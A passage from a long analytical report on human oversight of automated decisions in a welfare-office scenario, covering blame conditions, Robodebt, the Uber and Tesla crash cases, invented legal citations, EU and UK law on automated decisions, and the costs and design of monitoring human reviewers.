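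Sterz and colleagues also link the conditions for effective oversight to blame. They argue that a person who meets the first three (power, information and self-control) is morally responsible for what happens, and that oversight is effective when such a person also has fitting intentions. The first three can therefore determine whether an operator is open to blame at all. It would be unfair to blame her for a missed error if she lacked any of them through no fault of her own, but fair if she had all three and approved the file unread because she did not care. An operator who meets all four conditions can still make an honest error.

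The table applies the conditions to the benefits officer, first with her usual caseload and then with a limit of 30 seconds a file.

| Condition | What to ask | About ten minutes a file | Thirty seconds a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Could she change the decision in practice? | Yes, by overriding it and writing a reason | Hardly, because writing the reason takes longer than the limit |
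| Access to information | Could she have found out that the recommendation was wrong? | Yes, if she knows the rules and opens the payslips | Only if the error shows on the first screen |
| Self-control | Could she direct her attention and act on her own judgement? | Usually, though less so late in the day | Doubtful after hours of rapid approvals |
| Fitting intentions | Was she trying to protect claimants from errors? | Depends on her | Depends on her, but makes little difference |

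At 30 seconds a file, she reviews 19,200 files in a 160-hour month, and 384 of them contain a wrong recommendation. If she ignored the 30-second limit and spent ten minutes on each file, she would review 960 files, or 5%, and find about 19 errors. More than 18,000 claimants would still be waiting for a decision. However careful she was, she could not find most of the errors, so reprimanding her for missing one would punish her for the limit.

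The operator can still deserve blame for some things, such as approving a file whose first screen lists a claimant of 34 as a pensioner. A lack of control is also a poor excuse if she caused it herself, as a drunk driver does. She also knows that 30 seconds is too short to check a file, but whether she should have told someone depends on whether anyone would have listened and what she would have risked by speaking up.

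Most real caseloads lie somewhere between these two. An officer with three minutes per file could check a single claimant with no income but not a self-employed couple, so she would deserve more blame for missing an error in the first file than in the second. Operators may also exaggerate how rushed they were, but an office can check this against its logs. If an officer finished her queue by noon and did no other work that afternoon, she had time to check the files more carefully.

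An operator can also lack power while the organisation presents her as a safeguard. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious risk of badly designed oversight, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise students' grades in 2020. The algorithm set about 40% of grades below teachers' predictions. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

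The same test applies to the welfare office. It can change the 30-second limit, and it can tell from its own records that nobody can read a claim in that time. If the company that sold the system hid a fault from the office, some of the blame moves to the company, for the same reason that it moved from the officer to the office.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government set a caseload so large that there was almost no capacity to review any of it. Between 2015 and 2019, its welfare agency looked for overpayments by comparing the income claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where it lacked fortnightly figures, the system divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The system would average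 her income to A$500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights in which she claimed.

Officers had used tax records before, but they examined each mismatch themselves and could ask the employer for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year, whereas the agency planned about 783,000 for 2016–17. It could not have checked payslips for that many cases without far more staff. Instead, it told claimants to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, and used the average if they did not.

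Staff still answered calls and worked on some of the files, but an officer could follow every instruction without finding out whether the claimant had earned the money in the fortnights in question. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the process was creating false debts, but the scheme continued for more than two years.

Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

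Frontline staff lacked the power to change the method, and the process did not give them the information they needed to correct its results. Senior officials were in a much better position, since government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging needed new legislation. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of departments, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. Holding an organisation responsible can therefore include blaming individuals, provided they had control.

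### Human review as false reassurance

Robodebt removed most of the human review, but Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that keeping it can also do harm. His 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required meaningful human input. Green compared what the policies required of people with experiments on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot meet those requirements.

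Green's second criticism is that such a policy makes a flawed system look acceptable by promising human review, so an agency can adopt the system without fixing its flaws. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

Suppose a city council would refuse to buy a system that gets 2% of claims wrong. It buys the system after being told that officers will review every decision and catch 80% of the errors, leaving 0.4% of claims wrong. If the officers catch only 10% of the errors, 1.8% of claims end up wrong, four and a half times what the council expected. Once the system is running, some review is still better than none, but the council would not have bought the system without the promise of review.

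Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public could then examine that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green's argument is persuasive about the burden of proof, but less persuasive as a general judgment of reviewers. Some of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the algorithm, and the caseworkers in Wildeman's transcripts were hardly deferential. An agency that tested its reviewers with seeded errors might find that they catch enough of them to justify using the system. Green's proposal would require the agency to find this out before it started using the system.

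The EDPS reaches a similar position by a simpler rule. It wants deployers to presume that a system is deciding by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and to design the safeguards on that basis. The welfare office would then ask whether it would be willing to run the system without an officer.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Courts have treated control as a matter of degree, and the person nearest the machine has sometimes fared worst. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary.

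The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a feature meant to prevent needless hard braking then delayed its response by one second. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car drove itself.

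Vasquez had looked down repeatedly during the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that her phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to the show and had been reading work messages on another phone.

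In its 2019 report, the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a weak safety culture. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings.

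The legal outcomes were much more one-sided. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone. She could have watched the road and stopped the car, and nobody had forced her to look at a phone, so by the Sterz conditions she deserved some of the blame. But Uber also had power over the outcome, and it knew or should have known that people who watch a reliable machine stop paying attention. One of the failures the NTSB criticised was that Uber did not monitor its operator, which also counts against the idea that organisations should answer in place of individuals and leave them alone.

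### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a company by percentage. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and was reaching down for it when the car went through the end of a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

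McGee settled separately with the victims' side. At trial, Tesla argued that he alone was at fault because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and oversold what it could do.

On 1 August 2025 the jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was just under $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, although the jury considered the driver twice as responsible. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, declined to overturn the verdict. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

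The award's percentages divided responsibility for one crash, while the punitive damages addressed Tesla's conduct towards drivers in general. Tesla could change every car it sold, whereas McGee could make only his own safer. The same reasoning supports a heavier penalty for a welfare office that sets a 30-second limit for 200 officers than for any one of those officers.

The comparison has a limit, because Tesla built the system and McGee was its customer. The welfare office bought its system from someone else and gives orders to the person who uses it, so it has less control than Tesla over the software but much more over the operator.

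### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Sanctions on individuals are easiest to defend when a professional could easily have checked the AI's output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Anyone with access to a legal database could have found this out in minutes, but the lawyers stood by the decisions even after the court asked for copies. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly.

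In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 case in Alabama, the judge thought fines had proved too weak. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers over invented citations, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had used ChatGPT, and the other two had put their names to the filings without checking the citations. She did not sanction their firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and had acted reasonably once the errors were discovered.

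The lawyers met all the Sterz conditions except fitting intentions. They chose to use the tool, could look up every case and had no automated queue setting their pace. A lawyer also signs a filing personally and owes the court a duty that an employer cannot take over. The benefits officer has little of that independence, so these cases would be a poor model for disciplining her, unless the office gave her the time and means to check and she still did not.

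### What European law asks of deployers

The EU AI Act places its duties on organisations. Article 14 requires the provider, which develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to follow the provider's instructions, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Systems that assess eligibility for public benefits count as high-risk.

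These duties correspond fairly closely to the Sterz conditions of power and information. Neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time for each decision. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read the file, and a 30-second limit would then breach Article 26. No court has yet had to decide this.

Authorities can fine a provider or deployer that breaches these duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small firms. They cannot fine the officer under the Act, because she uses the system under her employer's authority and so is neither a provider nor a deployer. Her office may also avoid a fine, since each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies.

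An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July gave deployers more time to meet the high-risk duties, which were to start in August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. National authorities still gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). However, they cannot yet use these powers against a welfare office for neglecting Article 26.

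Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, with safeguards, where a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Fines can reach 4% of an organisation's worldwide turnover.

The Dutch data protection authority used Article 22 against Uber in August 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had cut off drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without a person reviewing the decision first. The authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for this and for telling drivers too little about it, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates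 that this was about 46% of the maximum. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

Uber's case was simple because it had no reviewer. Courts have also discounted reviewers whose role was only nominal. In an earlier case about British and Portuguese drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that the limited human involvement in some of Uber's dismissals was hardly more than symbolic. The EU's Court of Justice held that year in *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit-scoring company, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

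A benefits officer who approves everything unread could put her employer in breach of Article 22 without being in breach herself. This gives the employer a strong reason to make sure she actually reviews each case, either by cutting her caseload or by monitoring her more closely. Monitoring is usually cheaper. The AI Act has separate rules for AI that monitors workers, but a legal duty on the organisation can still lead it to put pressure on the operator.

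### The UK's Article 22A

British law now treats rubber-stamping differently. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with new rules, beginning with Article 22A. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) explains that the old law prohibited significant decisions made by machine alone, with a few exceptions, whereas the new rules allow most of them if the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records behind a disability claim.

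Article 22A counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The parallel rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same words and have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying them must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to predict or evaluate things about someone.

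The test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO applies this test to employers who use software to score job applicants. Most of the employers it spoke to said their managers made the decisions and the software only helped. The evidence often suggested otherwise, particularly for applicants with low scores, whom managers were unlikely to look at.

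In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager is trained to review every applicant but reads only the "green" applications and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. It says the employer must either make human involvement meaningful for every applicant or provide the legal safeguards, whereas a supporter of discipline might blame the manager for ignoring the training.

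The same process can therefore give one applicant a meaningful human review and the next an automated decision. An average review time or override rate across all applicants would hide this, since the manager who spends ten minutes on each "green" application looks diligent overall. To detect it, an employer would have to examine separately how the manager handled low-scoring applications.

Employers' own accounts of their oversight of AI are unreliable. In a government survey cited in the ICO's impact assessment, 84% of organisations that used AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight at all. But the ICO has warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). An organisation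 that says its reviewers are careful therefore needs records to prove it.

Some details remain unsettled. The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, including *What is ADM?* (2026), which tells organisations to consider together what the decision is, how significant it is and whether a person was meaningfully involved. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

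*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, argues that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm, which would move it further from the operator. The committee thinks powerful technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks. It wants an AI bill, a new regulator and strong sanctions for organisations whose use of AI damages human rights.

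The committee wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", as Crick (2026) reports in *Human rights in the loop*. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The officer with 30 seconds would not meet that condition. The government's deadline to respond has passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

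### Organisations act through people

The obvious objection is that individual officers still have to check the payslips, and if the office alone answers for errors, each officer may reasonably conclude that the errors are not her concern. Her manager may think the same, because he did not choose the system, and the executive who chose it may say that the reviewers were supposed to catch its mistakes. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems responsible for it.

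Some people also neglect the work even though checking machines is their whole job. OpenAI pays contractors to read users' prompts and grade its models' answers. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a September 2026 report by the news site 404 Media that several of them had been fired for using AI to do the grading. A larger fine for the company would not by itself have made those contractors do the grading themselves. The company would have had to respond by supervising them, improving their working conditions or threatening to dismiss them.

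Fines on organisations, like penalties for officers, are weakened because wrongdoing often goes undetected. At ten minutes a file, the welfare office needs about 200 officers for its 200,000 monthly claims. At 30 seconds, it needs 11. If an officer costs €50,000 a year, the shorter limit saves about €9.5 million annually. If a regulator has a one-in-ten chance of noticing each year, a fine would have to exceed €95 million to outweigh the saving. The usual ceiling for a public body under Article 26 is €15 million, assuming its country allows such fines, and taxpayers would pay it. The organisation also risks compensation claims and public anger, but as Robodebt's victims found, these can take years to arrive.

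This suggests that someone with control should answer in person, though it is still unfair to blame an officer who had none. Britain already holds senior bank managers personally accountable. Under its Senior Managers Regime, in force since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and one of them also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank had properly assessed whether its supplier was ready.

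A welfare office could divide its duties in the same way. A named executive would answer for the decision to use the system and for the evidence that reviewers can catch its errors. The officer's manager would answer for the caseload. The officer would answer for reading the files she has time to read and for reporting when she does not have enough time. Gaube and colleagues recommend a similar separation, in which some people review single decisions while others look for patterns across many decisions or check that the organisation follows the law.

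The written duties would have to match people's real powers, or the statement would only create new crumple zones higher up. A manager whose budget pays for 11 officers cannot give each of them ten minutes a file. If she has told the executive so in writing, the test that excuses the officer also excuses her, and the executive has to explain the limit.

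## The objection that monitoring harms workers

Discipline, feedback and organisational liability depend on detailed records of how operators work. Labour and privacy advocates object to the records themselves. They argue that data about a person's attention is intimate, and that employers who collect it to catch mistakes end up using it to rate staff.

The welfare office's log records when the benefits officer opens each document. Anyone who reads a few months of it can see roughly when she goes to the toilet, which afternoons she tires, and that she slowed down for six weeks in spring. The cause might be a new medication, a pregnancy or a death in the family. She told nobody at work about it, and the office never set out to learn it. An officer with dyslexia might look slow every day. A camera that tracked officers' eyes, as some cars track their drivers' eyes, would record much more.

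Once an employer has such data, it can easily use it for another purpose. Suppose the office logs review times to find confusing screens, and a year later has to cut ten jobs. The manager choosing whom to cut can already rank everyone by speed. According to *Employee monitoring* (2024), by France's data protection regulator, CNIL, workers at Amazon's French warehouses carried scanners that recorded each item they stored or packed. The company used this data to manage stock and orders, but also to plan work, train employees and assess them every week. Even Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend monitoring overseers, leave open how best to do it given the risk of such reuse.

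### Goodhart's law in a welfare office

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The same thing happens in offices. Long review times and overrides usually accompany careful reading, but if the office rewards them, an officer can produce both without reading anything.

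Suppose the office flags officers who often spend less than five minutes on a file, or who override less than 1% of recommendations. One officer keeps ten files open in separate tabs and approves one every minute. The log shows each file open for ten minutes, but she finishes her 1,000 files in under 17 hours. She also picks 15 files where a change will harm nobody, alters each payment by a cent and writes "rounding corrected" as the reason. This brings her override rate to 1.5%, so neither test flags her, although she has caught none of the month's 20 errors. A colleague who averages eight minutes a file and catches 16 errors has almost the same override rate and looks slightly hastier in the log.

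The five-minute rule also wastes honest officers' time. If 500 of an officer's files each month need only three minutes each, and she leaves them open for five to be safe, she loses nearly 17 hours that she could have spent on difficult claims.

Seeded errors are harder to game, since the easiest way to catch one is usually to read the file. But if the planted errors nearly always concern income, officers will learn to check the income and skip the rest, so the office should vary the errors. It should also choose some files for audit at random, because an officer who knows which numbers trigger an audit can avoid one.

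### Effects on performance, stress and satisfaction

Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, combined 94 independent samples totaling more than 23,000 people. They found that monitoring increased stress whatever form it took, and they found no evidence that it improved performance, which is employers' usual defense of it. Workers did have better attitudes when their employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

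In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached similar results from 63 studies containing 70 independent samples. The table gives their average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
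| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing online | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. If an office monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of monitored staff had above-average stress, compared with 46% of the others. The figure for counterproductive behaviour is also ambiguous, because employers may install monitoring where staff already misbehave.

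The correlations were much stronger for some kinds of monitoring. Where the monitoring system gave workers feedback, the correlation with stress was 0.27, and without feedback it was about zero. The correlation with job satisfaction was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without. This is a problem for proposals to replace punishment with feedback, since officers may find it stressful to hear what they missed even if nobody disciplines them. However, these comparisons are between different studies, and workplaces that give feedback may differ in other ways. Performance targets were also associated with lower satisfaction. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies, perhaps because laboratory participants, such as students sorting pegs for five minutes, have no job to lose.

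Neither meta-analysis measured how well people catch a machine's mistakes. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and many measured tasks such as data entry or call-centre work. Siegel and colleagues also excluded studies that electronically monitored hand-washing in hospitals, because hand-washing is a single, well-defined behaviour. Opening the payslips before stopping a payment is closer to hand-washing than to doing a whole job well, so the average of about zero may not apply to such a narrow check.

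Some evidence favours monitoring. *The Invisible Eye* (Bhave, 2014) found that employees handled calls better when they were electronically assessed more often. That result can help an employer decide how often to assess people it already monitors, but not whether to monitor them at all.

Newer experiments suggest that people resent monitoring by software more than monitoring by a person. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with about 1,200 participants. Some recalled being monitored by a person or an algorithm, some came up with ideas while monitored by one or the other, and some imagined working in a call centre. Participants monitored by an algorithm generally felt less autonomous and criticised the monitoring more, and they performed worse in the two experiments on generating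 ideas. In the call-centre experiment, people minded the algorithm less if its stated purpose was to help them develop. The experiments used brief tasks and imagined jobs, so the resentment might fade or grow over a year of real work.

### Amazon's fine in France

The GDPR restricts monitoring of this kind in two main ways. Under purpose limitation, an employer has to specify why it collects personal data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. An office that told its officers it logged review times to improve the software would therefore have difficulty justifying using those times to choose whom to dismiss. Under data minimisation, an employer may hold only the data that the purpose requires.

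In December 2023 CNIL fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. In 2019 its inspectors had visited two warehouses with 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. The regulator objected to three indicators. The first, called "Stow Machine Gun", signalled an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that haste causes mistakes. The second recorded scanner pauses of ten minutes or more, and the third recorded pauses of one to ten minutes. CNIL thought the system put workers under continuous pressure and might make them justify every interruption. It considered weekly statistics for each employee sufficient for appraisal and training.

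Amazon appealed in March 2024. On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reduced the fine to €15 million, as ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026) reports. The court held that all three indicators were lawful. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, it reasoned that the speed indicator helped to find storage errors and did not require anyone to work at a particular speed, that the idle-time indicator ignored pauses shorter than ten minutes, and that the latency indicator covered only the periods just before and after scheduled breaks. But the court upheld the finding that Amazon had kept all its quality and productivity indicators for 31 days without showing why it needed each of them for that long.

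The speed indicator closely resembles a flag for approving forty pages of bank statements in twelve seconds, so the ruling suggests that such a flag can be lawful. But the welfare office would need a different basis from Amazon's, such as its legal duty to provide real oversight. Amazon relied on its legitimate interests as a business, a ground that public authorities cannot use under the GDPR when they carry out their tasks.

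The court also did not set a general limit of 31 days. The office might justify keeping the results of seeded errors for eleven months, because a shorter record would mostly reflect luck. Keeping the exact second at which an officer opened each document would be much harder to justify.

An officer who wants to challenge a flag also needs to see the records behind it. Drivers for Uber and Ola used their GDPR access rights to obtain data about how the companies' systems treated them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a further package of amendments before the European Parliament could let employers refuse such requests when a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. A study for the European Trade Union Institute concludes that workers might then be unable to prove that they had been unlawfully monitored.

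### What the AI Act requires and forbids

Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of people at work (point 4, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). According to Recital 57, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, such systems may undermine workers' rights to data protection and privacy.

Under the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, for example, a tutoring platform's system is high-risk if it automatically suspends tutors whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks in a row. Under the same guidance, a system that marks quizzes in voluntary training is not high-risk if only the employee gets the results and nobody uses them to appraise her. By analogy, a model that scores officers' attention and reports to their supervisor would be high-risk, but a practice tool that showed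 the officer her own misses probably would not. A simple count of overrides probably does not count as AI under the Act, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers, but it does not need their agreement. This duty starts in December 2027, like the other high-risk duties for stand-alone systems.

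Since February 2025, a stricter rule in the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's recitals treat fatigue as a physical state, so the ban doesn't cover a monitor that detects a sleepy driver. It would very likely cover software that read the benefits officer's face for boredom, because a wrongly refused payment, however serious, is not a safety matter in the ordinary sense. It doesn't cover a log of which documents she opened, because the log infers no emotion.

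The rules on monitoring attention may soon become more specific. Stanciuc (2026), in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*, describes leaked drafts of the Quality Jobs Act, which the Commission planned to publish on 15 December 2026. The drafts would ban employers from using AI to assess workers' cognitive abilities or monitor their cognitive state from brain data. One draft would let governments make exceptions, for instance to track stress, focus and fatigue in high-risk settings. Such an exception might cover a nuclear control room but is unlikely to cover a welfare office. The text could still change before the Commission adopts it.

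### Who oversees the overseer

The office might buy a model that predicts which officers have stopped paying attention. If the model is high-risk, the office has to assign a competent person to oversee it. That supervisor then oversees the software that monitors the officers, who themselves oversee the AI decision system, and may accept the model's flags without checking them.

Having a human supervisor does not relieve the office of these duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that, in the Commission's view, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the Act exempts some systems that perform minor tasks, but not those that profile people. Scoring an officer's attention is profiling, so the exemption does not apply. Mitchell and colleagues mention "guardian agents", AI systems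 that would watch for failing oversight and alert or assist the user. These might help, but someone would have to check them too.

The Amsterdam ruling on Uber's dismissals shows how the second layer can fail. Turki reports that, for three of the four drivers, the court found that Uber had neither heard them nor shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

This regress is less serious than it looks, because each layer has far fewer cases than the one below. The welfare office's monthly test flags only 17 or 18 of its 200 officers, so a supervisor could spend two hours on every flag and finish within a working week. False flags are common, so she would also avoid the officer's main difficulty, which is looking for rare errors in a long run of correct decisions. A wrongly flagged officer also knows about the flag and can object, whereas a claimant may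 never learn of a mistake.

None of this helps with the inattentive officers the software misses, because nobody complains about a flag that never appeared. Finding them still requires random audits, and a busy supervisor may neglect those too.

### The claimants' side

The people affected by the decisions have rights too. The office's 200 officers receive 4,000 wrong recommendations a month, any one of which could leave a family without rent money. An officer uses the state's power over people who cannot take their claim to another welfare office, so it seems reasonable that someone should be able to check her work. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) that employers may monitor staff, but told national courts to consider whether the workers had notice, how intrusive the monitoring was and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

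This reply justifies only monitoring that benefits claimants. If monitoring doesn't improve performance, as the averages suggest, officers lose privacy and claimants may gain nothing. But claimants can benefit even if no individual officer improves. An office that discovers its reviewers miss half of the errors can cut their caseloads, repair the system or stop using it. It can learn this from the group's overall performance without identifying anyone.

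### Less intrusive designs

Team-level statistics would meet that need with little testing. If the office planted two errors a month for each of its 200 officers, it would have 400 results after one month. Testing one officer 20 times a month would take 20 months to produce as many. The legal burden might also be lighter, because the Commission treats a system that checks past hiring decisions for bias as exempt from the high-risk rules if it uses anonymised data and doesn't influence any current decision.

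The drawback of averages is that the office could not identify its worst reviewers. If 190 officers caught 80% of errors and ten caught none, the office's overall rate would be 76%, the same as if every officer had caught 76%. But in a team of three, an average would barely conceal any individual's performance.

Deleting monitoring data early limits what a manager can do with it later. The office could reduce clicks and review times to weekly totals and then delete the details, while keeping the recommendation and the final decision in the claimant's file. If the claimant appealed six months later, the office would have lost some evidence of how a mistake happened. It would also have to retain any logs that the AI Act requires it to keep longer, but it could restrict who saw the officer's name in them.

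Keeping monitoring records separate from personnel files deals with drift more directly. A unit outside the officer's chain of command would hold the records, much as airlines keep pilots' names out of their flight data. A written rule would bar managers from using the records to decide pay, promotion or redundancy. The office would have to announce from the start any exception for deliberate misconduct.

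Workers' consent is the most difficult of these safeguards. Individual consent is rarely valid under the GDPR, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. Collective agreement is more realistic. In German companies, for example, works councils have a right of co-decision over technology that monitors behaviour or performance. Officers who helped write the rules might well accept them more readily, though Ravid and colleagues give little reason to expect they would find the monitoring less stressful.

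Claimants take no part in such negotiations, however, and managers and staff could both be content with a test that almost nobody fails. If the office published its hit rate and examples of the errors it had planted, claimants' groups could judge whether the test was rigorous enough.

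## Whether accountability makes operators more careful

The averages for electronic monitoring do not measure how well people catch a machine's mistakes, but a smaller group of experiments tests whether they catch more when they expect to justify their decisions. Psychologists call this expectation accountability and distinguish it from responsibility. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) describes responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a readiness to explain one's actions. The benefits officer is responsible for her files from her first day, and she becomes accountable when she knows that somebody may ask why she approved one.

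### Students and pilots in flight simulators

The most direct test is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students flew simulated flights with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong directives. The experimenters told some students that they would have to justify one of four things afterwards: their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, the speed of their responses, or how well they kept a target centred. A comparison group did not have to justify anything.

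Students who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Those who had to answer for speed or for tracking the target showed no such improvement. The students seem to have put their effort into whatever they expected to be asked about. A welfare office that makes its officers explain their backlogs every month, but never their approvals, therefore probably won't reduce errors that way.

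Skitka's NASA report suggests why accountability might work. After the flights, 39 students who had used the aid said how far it had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. The more they said it had, the more errors they made, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Perhaps people check less when they think the machine is responsible for checking, and an interview makes them feel responsible again. But students who had followed the aid throughout might also have described that afterwards as off-loading responsibility.

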